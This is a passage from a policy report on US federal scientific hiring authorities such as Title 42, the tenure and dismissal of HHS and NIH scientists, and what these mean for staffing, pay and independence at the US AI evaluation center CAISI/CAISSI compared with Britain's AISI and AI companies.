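By then the office that used it was closing. Project 2025, a conservative plan for the next Republican administration, had proposed ending the research office's use of Title 42, according to E&E News' *Conservatives gear up for EPA revamp in 2025*. The Trump administration went much further, and on July 18, 2025, EPA announced that it was eliminating the whole office (Daly, 2025, *EPA eliminates research and development office as it begins thousands of layoffs*). EPA formally began reassigning the scientists to other offices on September 22, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Eliminated Office of Research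 and Development*.

Research continued in a smaller role at a new Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions, which opened in October. Some employees feared that the change would lead to political meddling in their work (Willson, Bogardus and Borst, 2025, *EPA finalizes reorganization of research office*). The government's offer of deferred resignation was accepted by 456 employees of the old office (Bogardus, 2026, *Where the ‘Fork’ took a bite out of EPA*), roughly 30% of the staff it had a few years earlier.

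Title 42 scientists were among those who left. PEER, a group that defends environmental employees, described a collective departure effective September 20 in its press release *En Masse Departure of EPA’s Top Scientists* (2025). It said experts on wildfire smoke, lead in drinking water and genetic vulnerability to pollution were leaving, many of them reportedly for Underwriters Laboratories, a product safety organization. PEER, which was campaigning against the closure, did not say how many left.

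PEER blamed EPA's decision to stop focusing on basic research. The hiring authority was also about to expire, and as of September 23 neither the House nor the Senate bill to keep the government funded would have renewed it. A fellow who had never held a permanent competitive-service job had no reinstatement rights when an appointment ended, so would have had to apply for an ordinary federal job like anyone else. Most appointees in 2014 had come from outside government, so many of their successors were probably in this position. Permanent authority would have removed the deadline but could not have kept the research office open.

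## 2013 to 2026: a rival authority and job security at the health agencies

In December 2016 Congress gave HHS another way to pay scientists well above the General Schedule by enlarging the Senior Biomedical Research Service, a separate corps of scientists dating from 1990. The change was part of the 21st Century Cures Act, a law on medical research and drug approval.

HHS was slow to use the new powers, and many of its scientists stayed on appointments under the 1944 clauses. In 2025 some of them learned that those appointments gave them little job security.

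### The enlarged senior service

The Cures Act raised the number of places in the service from 500 to 2,000 and the top salary from Level I of the Executive Schedule ($219,200 in 2020) to the President's salary of $400,000. It also opened the service, which had required a doctorate, to people with a master's degree in engineering, bioinformatics or a related or emerging field.

GAO's *Biomedical Research* (2020) describes the shortage these changes were meant to ease. In 2015 the FDA's science advisers reported that the agency could offer some private-sector doctors only about a quarter of their current pay. Two FDA centers had 14% of their jobs vacant in fiscal 2017, compared with 5% to 7% at other agencies.

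By May 2020, almost three and a half years after the act, HHS had not used the new powers. It had issued the regulations 18 days before GAO's report and still had to decide how many places each agency would get. FDA officials expected to need up to six months after that to choose members. GAO did not explain why the regulations took so long. According to the Federal Register (2020), HHS treated the rules as internal management, so public comment did not cause the delay. HHS may have felt little urgency, because it could already pay a scientist $275,000 under section 209(f).

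HHS (2022) later gave 1,261 of the places to NIH, 373 to the FDA, 103 to CDC and 16 to a small agency for health-care research, and held 247 in reserve. It is unclear how many of these places HHS has filled. Each agency must report every year on whether the service has improved recruitment and on what each member earned before and after joining. Nobody collected such evidence for section 209(f), so these reports would be useful to anyone designing an AI hiring law, if HHS published them.

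The service has a firmer legal basis than section 209(f). Congress capped its members' pay and number, and listed the civil-service rules that do not apply to them. At least three current or former members must certify that a candidate is qualified, whereas HHS policy requires peer review under section 209(f) only for people moving from other pay systems.

The $400,000 pay limit gives managers less of an advantage than it appears to, though, because an agency head can approve only up to $275,000. Anything higher needs the Secretary's approval, as it does under section 209(f). The service also generally cannot hire noncitizens, because the exception that lets them hold section 209(f) and 209(g) posts does not cover posts in the service.

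The Cures Act also seems not to have closed the old gap in financial disclosure. The service's pay band still starts at the bottom of GS-15, so a member earning $400,000 would not have to file a public report unless OGE had designated the post.

The same act gave the FDA a separate power to hire and set pay for scientific, technical and professional staff who work on medical products. There is little evidence of what this power achieved. The FDA still hired most new employees through the competitive service, according to FEDmanager's *FDA Engages in Strategic Workforce Planning, But Lacks Agency-wide Plan*, and it still struggled to match company pay. GAO's *FDA Workforce* found that the agency had no overall staffing plan, which makes it harder to tell whether the new power was filling the right jobs.

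### When a Title 42 scientist can appeal a dismissal

Most established federal employees can appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency. The employer must first give them notice and a chance to respond. HHS long maintained that section 209(f) appointees had no such rights.

In May 2014, CDC dismissed Renu Lal, a "distinguished consultant" under section 209(f), without notice or a chance to respond. The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) refused to hear her appeal because the law let HHS appoint her "without regard to the civil-service laws". The Federal Circuit appeals court overturned the board's refusal in *Lal v. MSPB* (2016).

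The court pointed out that the clause in section 209(f) covers appointing people but does not mention removing them. In 1990 Congress had extended appeal rights to most excepted-service employees with two years of continuous service in the same or similar jobs, unless they held temporary appointments of two years or less. Congress could have exempted special consultants from that law, as it had some other groups. One statute the court had considered earlier let an agency both "appoint" and "remove" people outside the usual rules, and another named the appeal provisions it set aside, but section 209(f) did neither. When the case returned to the board, the board found that Lal met the test for appeal rights, according to Midpage's *Renu B. Lal v. Department of Health and Human Services*.

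The law on fellows under section 209(g) is less settled, because the court did not rule on them. But that clause has the same wording on appointment, so the same reasoning probably applies. In the late 1990s HHS raised the maximum first term of a fellowship from two years to five, according to a notice on govinfo. The question matters more now because a fellow can pass the two-year mark during a first appointment.

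| Appointment | Length of service | Appeal to the board against dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Section 209(f), indefinite | Under two years | Generally no |
| Section 209(f), indefinite | Two years or more | Yes |
| Section 209(g), term of more than two years | Under two years | Generally no |
| Section 209(g), term of more than two years | Two years or more | Probably |
| Section 209(g), term of two years or less | Any | Generally no |
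| Senior biomedical service | Any | No |

Veterans with hiring preference need only one year of service. Whistleblowers have a separate route to appeal, which may be open to newer staff. In *Fishbein v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2006), the board ordered further consideration of a whistleblower appeal by an NIH official whose section 209(f) appointment had begun with a two-year trial period.

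None of this protects a fellow whose term runs out. Under OPM's regulations, an employee cannot appeal the end of an appointment on its stated date as a dismissal. The fellowship rules in the eCFR's *Service Fellowships* do not require HHS to give a reason for refusing an extension.

The 2015 policy still on HHS's website states that section 209(f) appointees have no right of appeal to the board, and requires them to sign a form saying so. That claim is incorrect for anyone who meets the test in Lal's case. Some dismissed scientists may have believed the form and never appealed.

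Title 42 appointees also have no automatic right to return to an ordinary federal job. Under the 2015 policy, someone who leaves a section 209(f) post must meet the usual civil-service requirements to get one, and their pay is then limited to what the General Schedule allows. Members of the senior biomedical service have slightly more protection. If HHS removes them without cause, it may, but need not, give former career employees a permanent GS-15 job and others a post for up to two years.

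### Expired terms in 2025

The last full public count of Title 42 appointees appears to be GAO's total of 6,697 for 2010. In *Skilled scientists at these government agencies are quietly being let go*, Rogin (2025) reported for PBS News that CDC had just under 1,000 in July 2025, not many more than its 929 in 2010. Most of NIH's tenure-track researchers and staff scientists held fellowships under section 209(g) in 2025, so the department-wide total was probably still in the thousands.

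The 2015 limits still cap pay under section 209(f) at $275,000 in base pay and $300,000 in total, unless the Secretary approves more. NIH's $350,000 ceiling presumably requires that approval. The 1993 cap on fixed-term appointees' pay is now $197,200.

HHS had routinely renewed fixed terms, but it stopped in February 2025. Union representatives told Rogin that no CDC or NIH scientist whose term had expired since then had been able to renew it. CDC managers phoned staff with the news, but could say only that the order had come from above. At one CDC office in Cincinnati, about 40 of the union's 200 members held Title 42 appointments.

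The unions' account overstated what happened at NIH, which had reversed some of these decisions in March. Three heads of neuroscience laboratories, all section 209(g) fellows, had been on unpaid leave since their terms lapsed and were due to lose their jobs on March 8. On March 4, nine outside scientists who reviewed the institute's work wrote to NIH's acting director and two senators. NIH then extended all three appointments, along with those of others in the same position, according to The Transmitter's *Acting NIH director extends appointments for senior neuroscientists on administrative leave*. One person with knowledge of the case said HHS relented because the matter became public.

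In July, when asked about the expired terms, an HHS spokesperson said that the department was "not pursuing mass dismissals of working scientists". Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had made a broader claim to senators in May, saying that as far as he knew HHS had not fired any working scientists. Both statements could be literally true while hundreds of fellows lost their jobs, because HHS could let their terms expire without firing them. No total for scientists who left this way seems to be available.

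### The institute directors

HHS can use section 209(f) to appoint the directors of NIH's 27 institutes and centers. The Cures Act gave most institute directors five-year terms, which HHS can renew.

On April 1, 2025, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya's first day, the administration removed four institute directors from their posts, Scientific American reported. HHS later dismissed all four and an NIH deputy director, according to COSSA's *NIH Senior Officials Terminated After Administrative Leave*.

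One of them was Jeanne Marrazzo, who had succeeded Anthony Fauci as head of the infectious disease institute. According to her court complaint, *Marrazzo v. Kennedy* (2025), she objected in meetings to cuts in clinical trials and to the new leadership's views on vaccines. HHS then proposed moving her to the Indian Health Service, citing its high vacancy rate, but put her on leave and never assigned her a job there. On September 4 she filed a whistleblower complaint and spoke to the press. HHS disputed her claims, and Kennedy dismissed her on September 26.

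By then Marrazzo had been employed for two years and two days, just over the threshold in Lal's case. But Kennedy's letter relied on the Constitution and on his statutory power to appoint institute directors. If courts accept that the power to appoint a director includes the power to remove one at any time, the ruling in Lal's case will give directors little protection. The government asked the court to dismiss Marrazzo's suit for lack of jurisdiction, but the judge refused on November 2, 2026, and the case is continuing (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Marrazzo v. Kennedy*). Two weeks after that refusal, NIH named a permanent successor (NIH, *Dr. John H. Powers III to serve as director* (2026)).

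Clifford Lane, an infectious disease researcher, had worked at NIH for 46 years when Kennedy dismissed him in December 2025. In Democracy Forward's *Renowned Physician-Scientist Challenges Politically-Motivated and Unlawful Firing*, his lawyers say that the dismissal letter had three sentences and gave no reason, and that the board took no action on his appeal in four months. It isn't clear whether he held a Title 42 appointment, but his case shows that a right of appeal may be of little help if the board is slow.

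HHS also let directors' terms lapse. Eric Green, head of the genome institute, left when his term ended in March 2025, although NIH had reportedly submitted the paperwork to renew it (Fierce Biotech's *Director of National Human Genome Research Institute departs*). NIH's review panel and Bhattacharya both supported Walter Koroshetz, head of the neurology institute, according to a letter quoted in The Transmitter's *After NINDS director ouster, 40 neuroscience organizations press U.S. Congress for oversight*, but HHS declined to reappoint him. By early January 2026, 15 of the 27 director posts were open.

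The administration did explain some of the changes. Bhattacharya wanted the infectious disease institute to work less on HIV and pandemic preparedness and more on diseases now affecting Americans. He told senators in May 2026 that this shift meant "we need some new leadership" (Bloomberg Government's *Acting Infectious Disease Director Departs Before Senate Hearing*). A shift in priorities is a legitimate reason to replace the head of a program, but it does not explain why HHS removed a neurology director whose performance Bhattacharya called exceptional.

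### Did HHS use Title 42 to place political allies?

In October 2025 HHS filled one of the vacancies, the directorship of the environmental health institute, with a close friend of Vice President JD Vance and without any apparent search, according to Undark's *At NIH, a Power Struggle Over Institute Directorships Deepens* (2026). The number of political appointees at NIH also rose from four to nine in the year to June 2025, though NASA, an agency of similar size, had more.

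There is no good evidence that HHS used section 209(f) or 209(g) for any of these appointments. But the rules on section 209(f) would have been little obstacle, since HHS exempts institute directors from the requirement to try ordinary hiring first. NIH traditionally used search committees that included outside scientists, but people close to the agency told Undark that it had not formed such committees for the latest searches. NIH said that experienced agency leaders would review the applicants and advise Bhattacharya. Lawmakers told NIH to keep outside scientists in the process in language attached to a spending bill, but such instructions are not binding.

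### Fast hiring and easy removal

The ruling in Lal's case shows that a law can let an agency hire people quickly without letting it fire them quickly, though critics of special hiring laws often assume the two go together. Section 209(f) lets HHS hire scientists without the usual competition, but after two years they have much the same right to appeal a dismissal as other federal employees. Congress, by contrast, let HHS remove members of the senior biomedical service at will.

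Easier removal would help an agency correct the expensive mistakes it will sometimes make when it pays someone $300,000 after a short hiring process. Michael Lauer, who ran NIH's grants program until early 2025, told Undark that supporters of more political control think it makes an agency answer to voters, though he also warned of short-term thinking and lost expertise. Some researchers have argued for limiting institute directors to terms of five to ten years. Fauci held his post for 38 years. Regular turnover would also be useful in AI evaluation, where knowledge of the latest models goes out of date quickly.

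But these arguments are stronger for fixed terms than for letting officials end a term early or refuse to renew it without explanation. An evaluator's job is partly to report things that companies and ministers would rather not hear. Suppose an evaluator on a three-year appointment reports, two months before it ends, that a model the government wants to use has weak safeguards. A manager who dislikes the report can let the appointment expire, and the evaluator will find it very hard to prove that the report was the reason. Colleagues whose terms are about to end may well write more cautious reports.

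Congress could reduce this risk by giving evaluators a single longer, nonrenewable term, or by requiring a written decision on renewal well before the end date. The three neuroscientists kept their jobs largely because outside reviewers spoke up for them, so a panel with outside members could also help. Its members would need protection from dismissal too. Marrazzo's complaint says NIH dismissed 43 members of its scientific review boards in 2025, including 5 of the 13 at her institute, although NIH's manual set their terms at five years.

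## 2023 to 2026: how the US AI evaluation body has hired

CAISI cannot use Title 42, so it has hired under ordinary federal rules and a few exceptions to them. These let it choose people fairly freely but keep most salaries under the General Schedule ceiling. But since 2025, a small budget, directors' short tenures and White House decisions have probably held it back more than hiring law has.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

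On President Biden's instructions, the Commerce Department set up the body as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It became part of NIST, which had 3,400 employees and no regulatory powers. By December 2024, groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose models the institute would test, were pressing Congress to fund it and make it permanent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024).

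One of the institute's first technical hires was Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that he was still its head of AI safety in mid-2026 and that its technical staff were widely thought to be among the best in Washington. So ordinary federal pay does not deter every leading researcher. The number it has deterred is much harder to know, because there is no record of people who never applied.

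The institute nearly lost most of its staff in early 2025. In February its director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced that she was leaving, a few weeks after NIST's director left. News outlets then reported that the Trump administration was about to fire as many as 500 NIST employees who were still on probation, which usually lasts for the first year in a federal job. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, thought the institute was "effectively done for".

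The cuts turned out to be much smaller. Axios (2025) reported that in early March NIST fired 73 probationary employees, none of them technical staff and 42 of them in the offices that ran the government's semiconductor program.

The institute was so exposed to dismissals because managers can dismiss new employees with little process, and a new team consists almost entirely of new employees. Title 42 would have left them exposed for longer, since its appointees generally wait two years for the right to appeal a dismissal, compared with one year for most permanent competitive-service employees.

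In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to NIST (2025), the center would be the AI industry's main government contact for voluntary testing. Dropping the word "safety" signaled a change of priorities, but the center kept testing models and that September published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

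On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). By the next day, NIST's careers page was using the evaluation body's current name, CAISSI, short for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

CAISSI does not seem to publish a headcount. In mid-2026 Transformer reported that Britain's AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISSI, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI had roughly 100 employees. CAISSI therefore probably had about 30 people across six teams, so losing two or three specialists could leave a team unable to do its work.

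### Pay bands, direct hire and borrowed researchers

NIST has its own pay system, which groups General Schedule grades into broader bands. In 2026, CAISI advertised technical jobs in bands IV and V. Band IV required a year's experience at the GS-12 level and band V a year at the GS-14 level, so band IV corresponds roughly to GS-13 and GS-14, and band V to GS-15. An employee on the General Schedule needs a promotion to move from GS-13 to GS-14 pay. At NIST, both salaries fall within band IV, and raises depend on performance.

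The bands give managers more room, but they don't solve the problem of senior pay. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argues that CAISI needs to pay senior researchers and team leaders more than a GS-15 salary. It points out that NIST could already do so through the government's senior scientific posts or excepted-service appointments. These routes would allow modest increases for a few people, but their pay would still be well below what an AI company offers.

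CAISI has hired staff mainly through direct-hire authority. On December 29, 2023, OPM issued a memo letting every agency use this authority for AI-related jobs, including IT specialists, computer scientists, computer engineers and program analysts, MeriTalk reported at the time. Agencies had to report their hires every quarter, according to a summary of OPM's *Government-wide Hiring Authorities for Advancing Federal Government Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). HHS never routinely counted its Title 42 appointees in this way.

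The same memo authorized temporary appointments in the excepted service. OPM meant them for people carrying out Biden's executive order on AI, for example by studying the workforce or helping new technical staff settle in. FedScoop reported that they were not for technical AI jobs. An agency could use one to hire somebody to help recruit AI researchers, but it could not hire the researchers this way, so the appointments were not an AI equivalent of Title 42.

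Agencies also cannot use direct hire to fill excepted-service jobs, because the direct-hire law covers only the competitive service, as OPM explains. The memo therefore made it easier to select AI staff but created no separate personnel system for them. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the direct-hire authority has remained in effect.

CAISI also works with people it does not employ. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited experts to join through federal hiring, as guest researchers, or through collaborations with non-profit organizations. NIST has long brought in outside researchers. In late 2024 it had about 3,500 guest researchers, students and postdoctoral scientists, slightly more than its number of employees. One CAISI team also takes researchers through a National Academies fellowship program, which has intakes in February and August.

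A guest researcher usually stays on another organization's payroll, so federal salary limits matter much less. CAISI can also borrow employees from other agencies, or from universities and some non-profits under a 1970 law on staff exchanges. But their home employers can recall them, and a testing program needs people who stay from one model to the next. IFP considers such loans a stopgap that could not staff even a minimal version of the center.

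### One job notice from 2026

In 2026 CAISI advertised a job on its Frontier Assessment team with the title "Member of Technical Staff", which Anthropic also uses. The new employee would design evaluations, compare American and foreign models, build testing software and brief officials. NIST posted the job on USAJOBS under a direct-hire authority, citing a severe shortage of candidates. NIST did not specify which authority, but the job was in the IT specialist category that the 2023 memo covers.

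Applicants answered questions about their technical qualifications and sent a resume of at most two pages. Reviewers ignored any extra pages. The application also included four optional essay questions, which were not scored. Applicants who answered them had to certify that the words were their own and that they had not used an AI model.

Personnel staff then checked the applications against the minimum requirements. All applicants needed IT-related experience that demonstrated attention to detail, customer service, oral communication and problem solving. Band IV also required a year of specialized work, such as AI research or building software systems. Band V required experience designing research methods or systems and leading technical teams.

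Applicants could not substitute a degree for this experience, and they did not need the degree that most senior Title 42 posts require. A second 2026 notice on USAJOBS, for the Agent Security team, accepted expertise in building AI software, machine-learning research or cybersecurity.

Because this was direct hire, the hiring manager received the applications of everyone who met the minimum requirements. Federal employees who had lost their jobs in cutbacks still had priority if they were well qualified, meaning they scored at least 85. Otherwise the manager could choose any of these applicants, and other NIST managers could hire from the same pool.

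The person selected had to pass a drug test and file a confidential financial report within 30 days of starting work. EPA's lawyers instead reviewed a Title 42 candidate's finances before the agency made an offer, which is safer when the candidate may own shares in an AI company.

The appointment could last up to four years without a new competition, although OPM's rules allow terms of up to ten years in this field. The first year could be a trial period. The employee would lose the job at the end of that year unless the agency certified in writing that keeping them advanced the public interest, so an official could remove an evaluator by taking no action.

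CAISI could thus select almost any qualified American who applied, which is most of the freedom Title 42 gives agencies in making appointments. A new law could do more to raise pay, strengthen the weak position of first-year staff, and perhaps let CAISI hire noncitizens, whom it does not employ.

### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISSI, but he was out of the job within days. He had the kind of experience that a special hiring authority for AI would be meant to attract.

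*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites sources who said Burns was still going through the entry process when the Commerce Department selected Chris Fall instead. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction, but did not explain why.

The Washington Post instead reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. Transformer also reported that the White House stepped in four days into his tenure, and attributed this partly to the administration's hostility toward the company. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defense secretary had declared it a supply-chain risk.

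The Post's explanation seems more likely because it gives a motive, and Commerce offered none. If the Post is right, the White House checked his background badly, since his LinkedIn profile showed he had worked at Anthropic since December 2024.

None of these accounts mentions a financial conflict of interest. Federal ethics rules provide remedies for owning shares in a company, but not for officials' dislike of a candidate's former employer. Higher pay would not have kept Burns in the job, and neither would a Title 42 appointment, which would have given him little protection so early. Other researchers at companies may now wonder whether to give up a secure job for one they could lose within a week. This could hurt recruitment more than a salary gap, at least among people from companies that have quarreled with the government.

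Fall had a more conventional background. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organization. In May he announced wider testing partnerships with AI companies, which he said would help CAISI "scale our work in the public interest" (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Later that month, without explanation, Commerce removed a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

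On July 20 Commerce confirmed that Fall was resigning after three months. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who had been director of NIST for three weeks, became acting head while continuing to run NIST. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

A temporary appointment might explain why Fall left, but not why Commerce had no successor ready. The department can recruit a director under existing law, and the job is influential enough to interest people who could earn more elsewhere. The delay looks more like a failure to agree on a candidate, or on what the center should do, than a result of the hiring rules.

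### The halt to published evaluations

In June 2026 officials told CAISSI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order, which Trump signed on June 2, put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

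The center has good reason to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help someone repeat the attack. But the pause also worried Ted Budd of North Carolina, a Republican senator who supported the administration's security aims. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026) told two White House officials that CAISI's work had helped outside researchers and exposed security flaws in Chinese models, and asked them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible".

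CAISSI still published some work after June. In July it and Britain's AISI released a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests. In August the senior Democrat on the House committee on China cited this assessment in a letter to Lutnick (Khanna, 2026) and complained that CAISSI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's own AI plan had directed it to study them. By November CAISSI had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

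The halt probably makes hiring harder. Interesting work can make up for some lost salary, as it seems to have done for some of EPA's Title 42 fellows, but part of the reward for researchers is publishing their findings and building a reputation on them. A job advertised as original research is less attractive if the results will stay inside the government, and an evaluator who leaves with no public work has less to show the next employer.

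### A budget for about thirty people

CAISI's small budget limits how many people it can employ, whatever the hiring rules. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, which ended in September. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, brought the yearly total to about $15 million. IFP, which wants Congress to spend more, compared this total with what the work would cost.

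| Budget | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | $10 million |
| Appropriation and loan together | $15 million |
| IFP's estimate for a minimal center | $26 million |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for all the work assigned to CAISSI | $84 million |

Transformer put the funding of Britain's AISI at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press put it at about eight times. The figures probably differ because one counts the loan and the other doesn't.

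IFP assumed an average salary of $195,200, the top of the General Schedule in Washington in 2025. It estimated that each technical employee would cost about $350,000 a year with benefits and overhead. At that rate, $10 million pays for about 28 people, with nothing left for computing or outside contracts. CAISI seems to have close to that many staff.

If Congress let CAISSI pay each of them $275,000, the usual limit on base pay under section 209(f), each would cost about $495,000 at the same rate of overhead, and $10 million would pay for only 20. The actual drop in staff would be somewhat smaller, because rent and equipment costs do not rise with salaries. But the authority to pay more, without a larger budget, would leave CAISSI with fewer testers, though perhaps better ones.

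Money may also explain why none of CAISSI's teams was hiring at the end of September. The loan was due to run out at the end of the fiscal year, and CAISSI could not count on Congress to approve the President's larger request. NIST has not given a reason, and the lack of a permanent director or uncertainty about the center's future could also have stopped recruitment. Changing hiring law would not help while there are no vacancies.

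### A closer link to the White House

CAISI formally reports to the director of NIST, but the White House has had a growing part in running it since about April 2026. Around then, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the center.

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to both men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with Commerce and a desire to have CAISSI's leaders closer to where the government makes decisions about AI. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its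 offices.

Supporters of the link think it could give CAISSI more standing and perhaps more money. The center has lacked influence. In June the government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's most advanced models. CAISSI appears to have tested one of them days earlier, but Transformer found that the results had little effect on the decision. The President's advisers and business leaders fought over it instead. When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, it did not name CAISSI among the agencies involved, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*.

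The British example gives this view some support. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and AISI is larger, better funded and apparently more influential than CAISI. But outsiders can see some of what AISI finds, because the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with new models have listed flaws it discovered. The same documents listed none from CAISI.

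Critics fear that officials close to the President could soften or bury findings to please the AI industry. They can point out that while CAISSI was still formally under Commerce, the White House reportedly forced out a director over his former employer, and that officials stopped the center's reports. Supporters of the link could answer that NIST's independence had already failed to protect CAISSI, so there is little left to lose.

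That answer understates the risk to the evaluators themselves. A tester who reports to NIST has a scientific manager who can defend an unwelcome result, even if the White House ignores it. If policymakers also supervise the testing, they can ask for a different conclusion before anyone else reads the first one. An informal arrangement makes this harder to detect because there may be no written record of who gave an instruction.

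The promised benefits are also uncertain. In November, the Associated Press still reported CAISSI's annual budget as $10 million, and moving three senior people out of a staff of about 30 could weaken the testing teams in the short run. Closer contact with the White House would be much less risky if CAISSI could publish at least a summary of each evaluation, so outsiders could compare what the testers found with what officials decided.

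## The pay gap with AI companies in the US, Britain and the EU

A researcher at the top of CAISI's pay range earns less than half of what an AI company pays a typical software engineer. A law like Title 42 could narrow the gap but not close it. Yet Britain's AISI has recruited people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on salaries no higher than CAISI's, so pay cannot be the only reason people join.

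### Government salaries

In December 2025 CAISI was looking for an AI research scientist to work in Washington or San Francisco. The job paid $120,579 to $195,200 a year, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. The higher figure was then the General Schedule ceiling, which has since gone up to $197,200.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has five levels of technical pay. The table lists the salaries from its job notice *Misuse Red Team*, for researchers and engineers who attack the safeguards on AI models. Applications closed on September 30, 2026.

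| AISI level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150 to £35,150 | £65,000 to £75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645 to £47,645 | £85,000 to £95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380 to £53,380 | £105,000 to £115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395 to £60,395 | £125,000 to £135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

At the exchange rate The Star used in May 2026, £145,000 was worth about $195,000, so AISI's best-paid researchers earn about as much as CAISI's. A new Level 3 researcher at AISI earns about $87,000, far less than the minimum for the job NIST advertised.

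These salaries are still very high by the standards of British government. When AISI advertised its first jobs in late 2023, it offered £85,000 to £135,000, while the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000, according to The Stack.

AISI pays researchers a base salary that looks like ordinary civil-service pay and adds a technical allowance on top, so it can offer more without moving them to a more senior grade. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary but different allowances. Researchers receive the allowance in their paychecks, but AISI makes its 28.97% pension contribution on the base salary alone. At Level 7, the contribution is about £21,600 a year, compared with about £42,000 if it were based on the full £145,000 of salary and allowance.

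Total pay at AISI doesn't always rise with base pay. In October 2025 a Level 3 researcher had a base salary of £35,720 and a total, including an allowance, of £65,000 to £75,000, according to IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*. A year later the base was 12% higher but the total was the same, so AISI had cut the allowance to offset the increase.

The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, pays less. It hires many of its technical specialists as contract agents in function group IV, which covers jobs that need a university degree. Basic pay starts at a little over €50,000 a year and reaches roughly twice that. Staff who move to Brussels from another country usually get a further 16%, and they pay EU tax instead of national income tax, so the salary is worth more than it looks. EU staff rules generally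 limit these contracts to six years in total.

### What a company researcher would give up

Company pay is harder to pin down because much of it comes as shares. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts median pay for software engineers in the AI industry, including salary and shares, above $500,000. Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood wrote the brief in March 2026 for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Their figure comes from Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their own pay. Safety researchers who know the newest models probably earn at least as much. The brief also mentions reported packages of up to $1.5 billion at Meta, a figure that is no use for designing a government pay scale.

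A safety researcher in San Francisco with a package worth $500,000 a year would give up $302,800 of it by taking a job at the top of CAISSI's pay range. The table shows how much of that gap CAISSI could close under three higher pay limits, and what happens if her package is larger.

| Limit on base pay | Share of gap closed, $500,000 package | $1 million package | $2 million package |
|---|---|---|---|
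| $250,000 (HHS policy for Title 42, 2012) | 17% | 7% | 3% |
| $275,000 (most an agency head can approve in the senior biomedical service) | 26% | 10% | 4% |
| $400,000 (Cures Act maximum) | 67% | 25% | 11% |

The $250,000 limit would add very little to what ordinary law already allows. According to Salvador and colleagues, agencies can pay staff bonuses of up to 25% of salary, as long as total pay stays within Level I of the Executive Schedule, now $253,100. A tester on $197,200 could get up to $246,500, which would close 16% of the gap. A bonus is less attractive than salary because a manager can stop paying it, but CAISI could offer one without waiting for Congress.

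The division between salary and shares changes the picture. If $300,000 of the researcher's package is salary and $200,000 is shares, the gap in salary is only $102,800. The 2012 limit would then close about half of it, and the Cures Act maximum would exceed her company salary by $100,000. (The split is only an illustration, and companies vary.)

Government has no equivalent of the shares that AI companies give employees. Anthropic's value went from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion, The Star reported. Shares worth $200,000 at the start of that period would be worth $45 million if their price had risen in proportion, but the real gain would be much smaller because the company has issued many new shares since then. A researcher who expects anything like this again will not leave for an extra $50,000 or even $200,000 in salary. Someone who has already made a fortune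 from shares may be able to afford a few years on a government salary, but would have a conflict of interest if they kept the shares.

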